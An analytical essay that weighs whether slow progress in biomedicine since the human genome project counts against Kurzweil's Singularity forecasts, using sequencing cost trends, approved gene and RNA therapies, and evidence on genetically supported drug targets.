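# Does Slow Progress in Biomedicine Count Against Forecasts of the Singularity?

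## What do forecasts of the Singularity claim, and where does medicine come in?

The Singularity is a predicted period in which technological change, usually driven by machines more intelligent than people, becomes too fast for anyone to foresee or follow. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the word this way in the 1950s, when he recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technological progress. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, popularised it in the 1980s and 1990s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a wide audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

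Kurzweil and other advocates of accelerating returns forecast the Singularity from exponential trends in technology, and they have long cited biology as well as computing. In 2010 several critics objected that the cost of reading DNA had fallen even faster than the cost of computing, but few treatments had followed. How much this objection matters depends on which version of the Singularity a forecaster has in mind and what the forecaster claimed about medicine.

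### The law of accelerating returns

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in every period, and exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor. Kurzweil illustrates the difference with a lake on which the lily pads double every few days. While they cover less than 1 percent of the water, the owner sees no danger and goes on holiday. Seven doublings later, the pads have multiplied 128-fold and cover the whole lake. Kurzweil thinks most people likewise forecast technology as if its growth were linear.

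Kurzweil (2001) attributes exponential growth to feedback, in which engineers use each generation of tools to build the next. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* gives a simple model of this for computing. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys, and W the stock of knowledge about how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. W therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, which means it grows exponentially. If spending on computers also rises exponentially, the growth rate itself increases. He reports this pattern in the historical data, with computing speed per dollar doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

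The model's growth forecast depends mostly on the second assumption, that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new design knowledge, however much engineers have already discovered. If discoveries get harder as a field matures, growth will be slower than the model implies.

Kurzweil accepts that progress with any single technique follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then flat. He expects a stalled technique to push engineers to another, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes that nobody could shrink further. By his count, Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes the fifth such technique in computing. The first was the electromechanical calculator of the 1890 US census.

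Kurzweil's statements of the law differ on how much of technology it covers. In the 2001 essay, he applied it to any evolutionary process, including all technology, and noted that information technologies allow the most precise measurements. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) wrote that it does not apply to technologies outside information. He gave the example of razors, whose move from one blade to four is no reason to expect eight. Under this narrower version, which matters most here, the price-performance and capacity of information technologies grow exponentially across successive technical methods.

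Narrowing the law to information technologies protects it from many counterexamples. One complaint in *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’*, posted on the forum LessWrong, was that Kurzweil had cherry-picked technologies that fit the law and left out plenty that did not. Aircraft speeds and construction costs don't count against the narrower law. But that law forecasts progress in medicine only if medicine is an information technology.

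### Where 2029 and 2045 come from

Kurzweil's best-known dates start from projections of computer hardware. In 2001 he estimated that the brain performs 20 million billion calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with a thousand connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. Extending his curve for computing, he expected a thousand dollars to buy that much computing power around 2023. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, even an estimate 100 times too low would delay the date by less than seven years.

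He thought hardware alone would not be enough, and he expected the software to come largely from scanning the brain and copying its methods. In the 2005 book he predicted good models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. He expected computers to then pass the Turing test by the end of that decade, which means conversing so well that a judge cannot tell them from a person. He told BBC Science Focus, in *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, that in 1999 he had first given 2029 as the date for human-level AI, and that this date was starting to look conservative.

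Kurzweil puts the Singularity in 2045. He still held to that year in an October 2025 lecture at MIT, according to MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*. By 2045, he said, people will have merged with AI and their intelligence will have grown a millionfold.

Kurzweil's two dates depend on medicine to different degrees. Human-level AI by 2029 requires computers, algorithms and, in his original plan, brain scans, but no new drugs. The merger he forecasts for 2045 depends more on medicine, because he expects molecule-sized robots to enter the brain through its capillaries in the 2030s and connect it to computers outside. Putting such devices into people is a biomedical project, and developers would have to show that they are safe. Slow progress in biomedicine would therefore threaten his 2045 forecast more than his 2029 one.

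### Three things people call the Singularity

Other forecasters mean something else by "Singularity". In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, sorted the usages into three schools and complained that people kept conflating them.

Kurzweil belongs to the school of accelerating change, whose members hold that technological progress speeds up because existing technology helps people develop more. In the strong form of this view, they also hold that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive. Separately from his claims about computers, Kurzweil claims that the rate at which people adopt fundamentally new technical approaches, across technology in general, doubles every decade. He supports this with fifteen lists of milestones in natural and human history, in which the gaps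 between events shrink toward the present. The agreement among the lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who compile such lists are likely to know the recent past in more detail than the distant past.

A second school defines the Singularity as a point beyond which prediction fails. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes it as a point at which "our models must be discarded". The cause would be greater-than-human intelligence, without which Vinge thought there would be only a glut of technical riches. He listed four ways such intelligence could arise: intelligent computers, large networks that become intelligent along with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. Any one of the four would be enough, and only the last requires advances in biology. Vinge said he would be surprised if it happened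 before 2005 or after 2030.

The third meaning is the intelligence explosion, a rapid growth in machine intelligence caused by AI systems improving AI. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that outdid people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than people can, and those would design better ones still. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) treated this as the core sense of the term, whether or not the process also speeds up.

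An intelligence explosion does not require other technologies to accelerate first. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by the research group Forethought, describes three cases, none of which includes medicine among the things AI must improve. In the first, AI has to improve only software. In the second, it must also improve chip technology, and in the third, chip manufacturing as well.

So only some members of the first school need medicine to speed up. If someone believes that technology in general is accelerating, that includes medicine, and decades of slow progress there would be evidence against the belief. Someone who expects a horizon or an intelligence explosion can accept that the drug industry is stagnant without changing their predicted date. They can see medicine as something that more capable machines might transform later.

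Yudkowsky also noticed that the schools are compatible in their basic claims but conflict in their strong ones. A forecaster who extends today's curves smoothly to 2099 predicts what lies beyond the horizon, and assumes that machines able to redesign themselves would keep to the pace of human engineers. Kurzweil draws on all three traditions. He quotes von Neumann, Good and Vinge with approval, and he describes machines improving their own design in an ever-faster cycle. But his confidence about dates comes from the curves. He also wrote that the Singularity would come from many intertwined technological revolutions, including genetics, rather than from computation alone. A critic who tests his forecast against medicine is therefore testing something he claimed, even if the same test would not apply to Good's claims.

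### Genes, genomes and medicine as an information technology

Almost every cell in the body contains DNA, a long molecule made of four chemical units that biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. A gene is a stretch of DNA that the cell usually uses as instructions for making a protein, and proteins carry out most of the cell's functions. The genome is all of an organism's DNA. The human genome has about three billion letters and includes some 20,000 genes for proteins. Genome sequencing means reading the order of the letters. It takes further work to find out what a given gene does, or what will happen to a patient if a drug interferes with its protein.

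Genome sequencing fits the law of accelerating returns very well. According to Kurzweil, biochemists in 1990 had just spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and doubted that anyone could finish within the planned fifteen years. At a constant pace the job would have taken ten thousand years, but with output doubling every year it would take fourteen. The public Human Genome Project announced its completion in 2003, and sequencing has since become far cheaper.

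Kurzweil concluded from this success that the law now applied to medicine as a whole. In 2010 he wrote that medical progress had historically been linear because it came from accidental discoveries. Now that scientists had collected "the software of life", medicine and human biology had become an information technology. He pointed to researchers designing treatments on computers and testing them on biological simulators whose scale and precision, he said, were doubling every year. They could also switch genes off with RNA interference and add new ones through gene therapy. Medicine would thereby gain the feedback that computing already had, where a better computer helps engineers design its successor. A new blood-pressure pill, by contrast, does little to help chemists find the next one.

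Kurzweil cites life expectancy as evidence that medicine used to progress linearly. He puts it at 23 years a thousand years ago, 37 two centuries ago and close to 80 today. By these figures, life expectancy rose by 14 years over the first eight centuries and by more than 40 over the next two, so the growth was not linear. Kurzweil had himself called human longevity "another one of these exponential trends" in *The Singularity*, a talk for the website Edge from about 2001. Life expectancy is also a loose measure of medicine, because clean water and better food kept many children alive too. The figures don't establish whether medicine progressed linearly before the genome was sequenced, so they can't show that sequencing it changed the course of medicine.

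The argument has a second gap. The law concerns the price and capacity of information technologies, such as how many letters of DNA a laboratory can read for a dollar, but patients care about treatments that work. Kurzweil's claim about medicine requires both reading DNA and curing disease to be information technologies, and one can accept the first and still doubt the second.

### How a drug reaches patients

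A new drug usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) that researchers think they can act on to treat a disease. Statins, for example, lower cholesterol by blocking an enzyme that the liver uses to make it. Chemists look for compounds that act on the target, often by screening large collections of candidates, and then alter the promising ones until the body absorbs them well and they have little effect on anything else. Researchers test the compounds on cells in the laboratory to see whether they have the intended effect, then on animals, mainly to check for poisonous effects and to find a dose low enough to try in people.

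Human trials normally go through three phases. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, to see whether it is safe and how the body handles it. In phase 2, they test it in patients with the disease, perhaps a few hundred, to get the first real indication of whether it helps and at what dose. In phase 3, they randomly assign hundreds or thousands of patients to receive either the new drug or a comparison, such as a placebo or the existing treatment. If the results are good, the developer submits them to a regulator, in the United States the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

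A drug commonly takes more than ten years to go from target to approval. The translation lag, the time between a scientific discovery and an approved treatment based on it, is even longer when years pass before anyone sees how to use the discovery. Some of the delay comes from paperwork and money, but some comes from the diseases themselves. For example, a trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks has to run until enough participants have had one.

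Genome sequencing helps most at the start of this path, where a gene linked to a disease may suggest a target. It can also help researchers choose which patients to enrol, but it does not make a phase 3 trial run faster. Kurzweil (2024) proposes replacing the trials with simulations. In *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan*, an extract from his later book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he expects simulated patients to supply in hours some of the evidence on safety and benefit that now takes years, after which the old linear models of medical progress will no longer fit. He grants that a simulation might miss something and pass a dangerous drug as safe, and that regulators will resist. A simulator that could stand in for a trial would also be very hard to build, because it would have to predict what an untried compound does in a human body, and much of the knowledge needed still comes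 from laboratories, animals and trials.

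## What was the argument that genomics had bad news for the Singularity?

On June 26, 2000, President Bill Clinton announced at the White House that scientists had a first draft of the human genome. Francis Collins, who led the public Human Genome Project, and Craig Venter, whose company Celera had raced against it, joined him. Clinton said the genome would "revolutionize" the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most diseases. Around the tenth anniversary, reporters and scientists checked how far medicine had come. Progress had been disappointing, and several writers used this as an argument against Kurzweil's forecasts.

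### The verdict on the first decade

Collins gave a timetable for the promise at a news conference in 2000, which Wade (2010) recalled in *A Decade Later, Genetic Map Yields Few New Cures*, an article for The New York Times. Collins said that genetic diagnosis would take ten years, and that treatments would begin to arrive perhaps five years after that. A complete transformation of therapy might take another 15 or 20 years. By 2010, only the date he gave for diagnosis had arrived.

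Even diagnosis was going badly. Wade described a study by Nina Paynter and colleagues at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, who tested whether 101 genetic variants (places where people's DNA differs) that earlier studies had linked to heart disease could predict which of 19,000 women would develop it over 12 years. The variants had no predictive value, and asking about family history worked better. Wade concluded that geneticists had to restart their search for the causes of common diseases almost from scratch.

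Drug companies had spent billions of dollars on genomics and were just starting to bring several genome-guided drugs to market. Harold Varmus, who was about to take over the National Cancer Institute, told Wade that genomics was a way of doing science rather than medicine. Eric Lander, who directed the Broad Institute, a large genomics centre, thought nobody could say whether treatments would follow.

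Collins reached a similar verdict about his own project. In *Has the revolution arrived?*, an essay for Nature, Collins (2010) wrote that the project had not yet directly affected the health care of most people. The exceptions he listed, quoted in Medical Xpress (2010), included powerful new drugs for some cancers, genetic tests that predict whether people with breast cancer need chemotherapy, and ways to predict how patients will respond to more than a dozen drugs. He also went back to the slides of his old talks. Some of the forecasts on them, listed in *The efficacy of predicting gene prediction* (2010), were far more modest than Clinton's. They included predictive tests for a dozen conditions and ways to reduce the risk of several of them.

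Collins still expected a revolution. Fortune's *The great DNA letdown* (2010) reports that he cited a "First Law of Technology", which says that people overestimate what a new technology will do in the short term and underestimate what it will do in the long term. This may be true of genomics, but a disappointing first decade can't confirm it, because a technology that never pays off would also have one. In August 2010, Collins conceded that premature hype was behind many of the early predictions, according to Reuters' *Ten years on, genomic revolution only just starting* (2010).

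Ken Johnson, of the American drug industry's trade association, wrote to the Times that targeted therapies from genomic research had already saved many lives, mostly in cancer. His employer had an interest in that conclusion, but Collins's list also includes cancer drugs. Nobody in this debate established that genomics had produced no treatments, so the critics' case depends on there being few treatments compared with what people had expected and with how quickly sequencing had improved.

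### Sequencing outruns Moore's law

The comparison with computing came from Carr (2010), *A decade after the human-genome project*, the opening article of a special report on biology in The Economist. Carr cited Lander's calculation that sequencing at the Broad Institute cost a hundred-thousandth of what it had ten years before. Carr put the gain in computing over a decade at a little more than 30-fold, which is one doubling every two years.

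A blogger for Discover magazine said they almost didn't believe the accompanying chart. Their post, *Genomics has bad news for the Singularity*, repeats Carr's most striking figures. The first human genome took 13 years and $3 billion to read, while the latest machines could read one in eight days for about $10,000. The company Pacific Biosciences hoped that within three years it could read one in 15 minutes for less than $1,000.

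The $3 billion figure exaggerates the fall in price because it was the budget of the whole Human Genome Project. Wade put the cost of the first completed genome at about $500 million, which makes the fall 50,000-fold instead of 300,000-fold. Medical Xpress gave a smaller figure, 14,000-fold between 1999 and 2009. Even on the blogger's faster version of Moore's law, in which computing per dollar doubles every 18 months, computing improves about 100-fold in a decade, which is less than a hundredth of that smaller figure.

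The blogger also exaggerated the gain, comparing the decade's progress in sequencing to going from ENIAC, an early electronic computer, to the iPad in fifteen years instead of sixty. A 100,000-fold gain is about 17 doublings, which would take computing about 25 years, not sixty, at one doubling every 18 months. None of this affects the basic argument that if exponential improvement in a tool were enough to transform the field that uses it, medicine should have been among the first fields to change.

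According to the blogger, genomics had shown in less than a decade that a technology can become faster and cheaper without yielding applications or changing daily life. Drugs and treatments based on genomic research were close to non-existent, and diagnostic tools were scarce. The blogger told futurists that "acceleration alone isn't enough to build the future". The blogger was responding to Kurzweil, who, on the blogger's reading, extends Moore's law to all technology and expects real artificial intelligence, self-replicating nanorobots and human-machine hybrids to be abundant by 2045.

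One remark in the post counts against its argument. The blogger writes that researchers were only now making progress because they could not previously afford to sequence many genomes. If so, applications required larger price falls than the early ones. An advocate of accelerating returns could accept that explanation and expect the treatments to follow.

Carr drew roughly that conclusion. He wrote that in the first ten years neither the drugs nor personalised medicine appeared, and investors lost their money. But he thought it would be wrong to call the project a waste. He saw the race between Collins and Venter as only the start of a much longer effort. Biologists had run into a series of obstacles, the worst being that they had too few genomes to compare, but these obstacles were now disappearing. Carr and the blogger agreed about the prices and the missing drugs, but disagreed about what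 the ten-year gap between the two meant.

### Horgan and the "Kurzweil Fallacy"

Wade's article ran on the front page of The New York Times on June 13, 2010, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Human Genome, a Decade Later* (2010). The business section that Sunday carried a long profile of Kurzweil that some readers found admiring. The science journalist John Horgan wrote about the contrast in *Singularity Schtick*, a Scientific American post that the Discover blogger later cited with approval.

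Horgan disputed Kurzweil's argument that the brain must be far simpler than it looks, because its design is in the genome, and the genome can be compressed to about 50 million bytes. Kurzweil thought engineers could handle that much complexity. Horgan replied that for a decade or two both neuroscience and genetics had mainly been uncovering deeper levels of complexity, which had thwarted medical applications. As evidence, he cited recent journalism, including Wade's article and its companion by Andrew Pollack, who reported that some experts thought the genome project had temporarily bogged down the drug industry with too much information. He also pointed to a string of failures among targeted cancer drugs and treatments for Alzheimer's disease.

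This connects genomics to AI more closely than the Discover post does. Kurzweil's figure limits how much information the genome can contribute to the brain's design, but not how long people will need to work out what that information does. Years after sequencing the genome, biologists still could not use it to explain most common diseases, and they might have the same trouble with the brain. But Horgan's point applies only to forecasters who expect people to build AI by copying the brain, as Kurzweil did. It doesn't affect I. J. Good's argument, which leaves open how people will build the first machine that outdoes them.

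The most general version of the objection appeared in HuffPost's *Hogwash About the Singularity Is Here*, which coined the term "Kurzweil Fallacy" for predicting the future by extrapolating trends such as memory density, processor speed and DNA sequenced per dollar. The essay argues that exponential growth does not usually last, and that even if it did, people's ability to do useful things with computers or to cure diseases would improve much more slowly. Packing more memory into a chip or reading DNA more cheaply is hard, but the essay argues that it is far easier than writing software that simulates human thought or inventing a treatment that greatly helps patients.

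The second objection is more relevant here, since the price of sequencing had shown no sign of levelling off. It is that progress in what engineers measure (letters per dollar, calculations per second) is different from progress in what people want (cures, thinking machines). The essayist quotes a similar point about computing from the Times profile, in which William Bainbridge of the US National Science Foundation said that exponential gains in computing power were not bringing exponential results.

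The essayist admits to knowing more about genetics than about computer science, and nearly all of the detailed evidence comes from biology. Sequencing had improved rapidly for two decades, but scientists had made only modest progress in predicting a person's traits from their genes, mainly because most traits depend on many genes and on the environment. New drugs often helped only a little, and the ones that worked well had serious side effects. For instance, an antibody that treats rheumatoid arthritis can leave patients open to dangerous infections. The essayist saw no reason to think that medical nanorobots would be free of such trade-offs. The essayist offers little about software that simulates human thought, beyond Bainbridge's remark and the assertion that such software is hard to create.

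### The argument in premises

None of the critics set out their reasoning step by step. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Between 2000 and 2010, the cost of genome sequencing fell much faster than the cost of computing.
2. Few genome-based treatments reached patients in that time, although many experts had expected the genome to transform medicine.
3. Therefore, a technology can improve exponentially without the expected applications arriving at anything like the same pace.
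4. Kurzweil forecasts the Singularity by starting from exponential trends in technology and inferring when people will have certain applications, such as human-level AI.
5. Getting from cheap computing to those applications is like getting from cheap sequencing to treatments, in whatever respects made the treatments slow.
6. Therefore, the Singularity will come later than Kurzweil forecasts, or is less likely to come at all.

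Step 3, the weak conclusion, follows from the first two premises, and one example is enough to establish it. It refutes the belief that a cheaper tool guarantees results. But Kurzweil never expected hardware alone to produce human-level AI, so he can accept step 3 without changing his predicted dates.

Step 6 is the strong conclusion, and it needs premise 5. Without that premise, genomics is one case in which a cheaper tool was not enough, and a forecaster can answer with cases in which it was, such as the cheaper computing that brought the personal computer and the internet. Which kind of case AI resembles depends on why treatments were slow to arrive. The delay may not carry over to software if it happened because living things are complicated and drugs must be tested on people over several years, but it does carry over if cheaper tools generally fail to solve hard problems. The Discover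 blogger moves from genomics to the Singularity without arguing for premise 5. Horgan supports it for AI modelled on the brain, and the HuffPost essayist asserts it for software in general.

Even if premise 5 is true, how much it matters depends on how long a delay Kurzweil had already allowed for. He predicted brain-scale computing for a thousand dollars in 2023 and human-level AI in 2029, which leaves about six years to turn cheap hardware into a working mind. The draft genome was ten years old when the critics wrote, and treatments were still few. A similar delay in AI would make his 2029 date some years too early. To conclude that human-level AI might never arrive, a critic would need evidence that the gap between tool and application can last indefinitely, and a single decade of genomics isn't enough to show that. Leon Rosenberg and Huntington Willard, two geneticists who replied to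 the Times, thought the gap in medicine was usually 25 years or more, even for discoveries that eventually proved useful.

A critic can also reach the strong conclusion without the analogy by replacing premise 5 with the claim that the Singularity depends on medicine itself. This is true of the merger of people and AI that Kurzweil forecasts for 2045. If medicine stays slow, the robots he expects to enter the brain will be late, whether or not software resembles drug development. The essayist's doubts about nanorobots fit this version best, but it applies to fewer forecasts than the analogy does.

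Medicine's record bears most directly on Kurzweil's claim that medicine has become an information technology, which the numbered argument leaves out. A critic can test that claim with only a record of how many treatments arrived and how much they helped, without relying on an analogy between drugs and software or any view about the Singularity.

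## How much cheaper did sequencing become, and what treatments followed?

In 2010, the critics pointed out that sequencing was getting cheaper but treatments were scarce. Sixteen years later, sequencing is far cheaper still, though most of the drop in price came before 2016. Several kinds of genome-based treatment that did not exist in 2010 are now on the market, but most treat rare diseases.

### The cost of a genome

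The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which has long tracked sequencing costs, estimates that scientists spent between $500 million and $1 billion on sequencing the first human genome. By 2003, a second genome would have cost about $50 million.

NHGRI also collected regular cost figures from the sequencing centres it funds. According to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, these run from September 2001, when a genome cost about $95 million, to May 2022. Komadina's *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs* gives the 2022 figure as $525. The cost therefore fell about 180,000-fold in just under 21 years. Computing power that doubled every two years, the version of Moore's law that NHGRI uses for comparison, would have grown about 1,300-fold in the same time.

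The fall was very uneven. NHGRI's figures imply three periods:

| Period | Cost per genome at start | Cost per genome at end | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to 2006 | $95 million | $14 million | just under 2 years |
| 2006 to late 2015 | $14 million | under $1,500 | about 9 months |
| Late 2015 to May 2022 | under $1,500 | $525 | more than 4 years |

Until January 2008, the sequencing centres were refining the chemistry used in the Human Genome Project, and costs fell at about the pace of Moore's law. The centres then switched to a new generation of machines. According to DataHub, a genome cost around $3 million that month and around $750,000 later that year.

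*The $100 genome* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2023) describes how the most common of these machines work. Technicians split the DNA into single strands, break the strands into short fragments and place them on a glass surface. The machine attaches colour-coded tags to the letters, and a laser records the colours one letter at a time. The fragments are only 75 to 150 letters long, compared with 500 to 600 under the old method, but the machine reads enormous numbers of them at once. A computer then works out where each fragment belongs, using the genome from the Human Genome Project as a guide.

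Kurzweil's law predicts this kind of change, in which engineers move to a new technique and progress speeds up again. But progress with the new technique slowed too, and after 2015 sequencing costs at the NHGRI centres fell at less than half the pace of Moore's law.

Kurzweil (2024), in *Ray Kurzweil explains how AI makes radical life extension possible*, describes a smoother fall than this. He gives prices of $50 million for 2003 and $399 for early 2023, and says costs fell by around half each year on average. The price fell by a factor of about 125,000, which is just under 17 halvings in 20 years. That is one halving about every 14 months, or a fall of about 44 percent a year. His summary is roughly right, but small differences compound, and 20 annual halvings would have brought the price down to $48.

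Kurzweil mentions a brief plateau from 2016 to 2018 and slower progress during the COVID-19 pandemic. These two periods cover most of the time between late 2015 and the end of NHGRI's series. He expects AI to make sequencing costs fall faster again. It may, but by 2023 the slow period had lasted about seven years, which is long for an interruption.

NHGRI's figures include labour, chemicals, machines and the first processing of the data. They leave out assembling the sequence, finding where it differs from the reference and interpreting those differences. A doctor needs all of these steps before a genome can help a patient.

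### What laboratories and patients pay now

Since NHGRI's series ended, the best evidence on prices has come from companies that sell sequencing machines. Ultima Genomics announced a $100 genome in 2022. It had replaced the costly glass surface with a silicon wafer that holds more DNA, and it used machine learning to turn optical signals into DNA letters. Illumina, the market leader, responded the same year with a machine that could sequence a genome for $200.

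Prices have kept falling in 2026. In February, a third company, Element Biosciences, announced a benchtop machine that reads a genome for $100 (Human Progress, *San Diego Startup Goes Toe to Toe With Gene Sequencing Giant Illumina*, 2026). In October, Ultima Genomics (2026) announced a $60 genome, with each letter read 30 times on average to catch errors. One of its machines can now sequence up to 60,000 genomes a year.

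These prices are not directly comparable with NHGRI's costs. In Science's *A $100 genome?* (2022), the computational biologist Lior Pachter and others objected that Ultima's $100 covered only the chemicals, not the labour, the machine or the steps before and after sequencing. Pachter also found errors in Ultima's data where the same DNA letter occurred three times in a row. A human genome has at least 1.4 million such runs. Ultima's 2026 machines read both ends of each DNA fragment, which the company says improves results in repetitive regions.

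Even if $60 were the full cost, the cost would have halved about every 28 months since late 2015, a little slower than Moore's law. The critics were impressed in 2010 that sequencing was improving faster than computing. That was true of their decade and is still true of the whole period since 2001, but not of the last eleven years.

A more complete product costs more. Illumina (2026) lists a genome at $395, including all consumables and analysis, using a method that also covers regions ordinary machines read badly. Human Longevity (2026) sells clinical-grade sequencing to consumers for $599. In hospitals, interpreting the genome and counselling the patient often cost several thousand dollars, according to the Genetic Literacy Project, and insurers do not always pay. If those services cost $3,000, cutting the price of sequencing from $1,000 to $60 would reduce the total bill by less than a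 quarter.

### Diagnosis improved sooner than treatment

Cheap sequencing has improved diagnosis faster than treatment, because a diagnosis can help patients before anyone invents a new drug. When ordinary tests can't identify a child's disorder, sequencing the genome can reveal the faulty gene responsible. The family then has an explanation, and doctors can sometimes choose a better existing treatment.

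In early 2023, the Genetic Literacy Project reported that American doctors mainly used genome sequencing to diagnose unexplained illnesses and to help choose treatment for certain cancer patients. Michael Bamshad, who heads genetic medicine in the University of Washington's pediatrics department, said newborn intensive care units were also starting to use it, but that the practice was not yet widespread. Sequencing is much more common in prenatal screening. Since 2011, laboratories have screened for Down's syndrome by sequencing fragments of fetal DNA in the mother's blood, and millions of pregnant women have had such a test.

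The benefit of sequencing healthy people is less certain. The Genetic Literacy Project cites several studies in which nearly 12 percent of healthy people had a variant that raised their risk of a disease doctors can monitor, treat or prevent. That figure doesn't measure how many of them would have become ill, or how many avoided illness because they were warned.

The Discover blogger's complaint that diagnostic tools were scarce was fair in 2010, when genetic tests for common conditions such as heart disease predicted very little. It is much less fair now for single-gene disorders, the ones sequencing can identify most clearly.

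### How many genome-based treatments are there?

The number of genome-based treatments depends heavily on the definition. The broadest definition covers any treatment whose target, design or choice of patients depended on knowledge of human genes. That would include insulin made by bacteria that carry the human insulin gene, even though this insulin went on sale in 1982, long before anyone had sequenced the human genome.

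A stricter rule tests the critics' claim better. It counts only treatments that supply or edit a gene to treat an inherited disorder, or that act on the RNA copy of a particular human gene. Cells copy a gene into RNA before making a protein from it, so a drug that blocks or alters the RNA can change how much of the protein they make, or which form. Designing any of these treatments requires knowing the gene's sequence.

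The counts below come from applying both rules to the lists of approved products in the *Gene, Cell, & RNA Therapy Landscape Report* (2026), which the drug-data company Citeline publishes with the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy. Only the first two rows meet the stricter rule.

| Class of treatment | Approved anywhere by end of 2010 | Approved anywhere by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gene therapies for inherited disorders | 0 | 17 |
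| RNA drugs that act on the RNA copy of a human gene | 0 | 20 |
| Immune cells engineered to attack cancer | 0 | 17 |
| Other gene therapies, mostly for cancer | 3 | 11 |
| Other RNA drugs | 1 | 4 |

The total rose from four to 69, and under the stricter rule from zero to 37. The three gene therapies that existed in 2010 were cancer treatments approved only in China or the Philippines. The one RNA drug, Macugen, treats an eye disease and had been approved in the United States and Europe.

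These totals leave out 13 RNA vaccines, nearly all against COVID-19. Vaccine makers designed them from viral genes, so they don't count as treatments based on the human genome. They do show that sequencing can quickly lead to a product that reaches huge numbers of people. The lists also have omissions, such as Glybera, a gene therapy that European regulators approved in 2012 and its maker later withdrew.

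Only one of the 69, Casgevy, uses gene editing, which changes a patient's own DNA at a chosen place. Regulators first approved it in 2023, and it treats sickle cell disease and a related blood disorder, thalassemia. Doctors remove blood-forming cells from the patient, technicians edit the cells with the DNA-cutting tool CRISPR, and doctors then return them to the patient.

A second gene-editing treatment may follow soon. Intellia Therapeutics (2026) expects American regulators to decide by March 10, 2027 whether to approve lonvo-z for hereditary angioedema, a rare disorder that causes attacks of swelling. It would be the first approved CRISPR treatment that edits cells inside the body. In a phase 3 trial with 80 patients, those given a single dose had 87 percent fewer attacks between weeks 5 and 28 than those given a placebo. In that period, 62 percent of the treated patients had no attacks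 and needed no other treatment for the disease, compared with 11 percent on placebo.

Citeline's lists exclude most targeted cancer drugs, which act on molecules that drive particular tumours. This class has no agreed definition, so any total would depend on the definition used. Some important targeted drugs already existed in 2010. Trastuzumab, which American regulators approved in 1998, treats breast cancers with too much of a protein called HER2, and imatinib, which they approved in 2001, blocks an abnormal protein that causes one type of leukaemia. Many more have followed. But researchers had identified the targets of both drugs years before the draft genome, so these two depended more on the genetics of the 1980s than on cheap sequencing.

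The remaining class, drugs whose targets have support from human genetics, overlaps with all the others. It also includes ordinary pills and antibodies whose developers may never have looked at the genetic evidence. Ustekinumab, an antibody for the skin disease psoriasis, belongs to this class. *Shared etiology of Mendelian and complex disease supports drug discovery* reports that researchers successfully repurposed the drug for Crohn's disease, a bowel disease, after linking variants in a related gene to that illness. A list of approvals is not enough to count this class, because someone first has to match each drug's target with the genetic findings.

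### How many patients do they reach?

Counting approvals makes progress look broader than it is, because companies often develop several products for the same disease. Of the 20 RNA drugs in the stricter count, four treat Duchenne muscular dystrophy and four treat a rare disease in which a protein called transthyretin builds up in nerves or the heart. The 37 treatments cover just over twenty diseases, out of several thousand that scientists have traced to single genes. Fifteen of the 17 engineered-cell treatments are for cancers of the blood or lymph system, and each of those fifteen attacks one of the same two proteins.

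Most of the diseases are also rare. Caremark's *Gene Therapy Report Q2 2026* (2026), which helps American health plans prepare for new treatments, estimated that one expected use of gene therapy, treating severe beta-thalassemia in children aged 5 to 11, would have 60 potential patients nationwide.

Gene therapies for inherited disorders have probably been given to thousands of people worldwide, perhaps a little over ten thousand, judging from how common the diseases are. Engineered immune cells have probably been given to tens of thousands. The RNA drugs reach more people, mainly because one of them, Leqvio, treats high cholesterol, which is very common.

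Targeted cancer drugs have so far done the most good and help far more people than any of these treatments, although they are the hardest to credit to the genome project. Doctors worldwide diagnose more than two million breast cancers a year, and roughly 15 to 20 percent of them have too much HER2. Trastuzumab could therefore suit more than 300,000 new patients each year, though many live where hospitals cannot afford it.

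### Does genetic evidence make a drug more likely to succeed?

Genetics may have helped developers choose the right target even for treatments that do not contain a gene or act on one directly. Most drugs fail in human trials, often because the target turns out not to matter much for the disease. Studying people with natural variants in the target's gene can help show beforehand whether the target matters. If a variant that weakens a protein also protects against a disease, a drug that blocks the protein has a better chance of working.

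In 2015, Matthew Nelson and colleagues tested whether genetic evidence helps predict which drugs succeed. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* describes how they listed pairs of drugs and diseases and checked whether genetic studies had linked each drug's target to the paired disease or a similar one. Approved drugs had such support more often than drugs that had not been approved, and drugs with support were more likely to advance at each phase of trials. Nelson's team estimated that choosing a genetically supported target could double a drug's chance of success.

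In *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (2019), King and colleagues tested the claim on data that had not existed when Nelson's team did its analysis, and confirmed the result. This makes it less likely that the doubling was an accident of the original data. The advantage was greatest where the genetic variant changed the protein itself, leaving little doubt about which gene was responsible.

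In a 2024 follow-up, *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter, Nelson and colleagues used another decade of genetic findings and reached a higher estimate. They estimated that drug mechanisms with genetic support are 2.6 times as likely to go from clinical trials to approval as those without it. The advantage varied between areas of medicine and was greater when researchers were more confident about which gene caused the effect.

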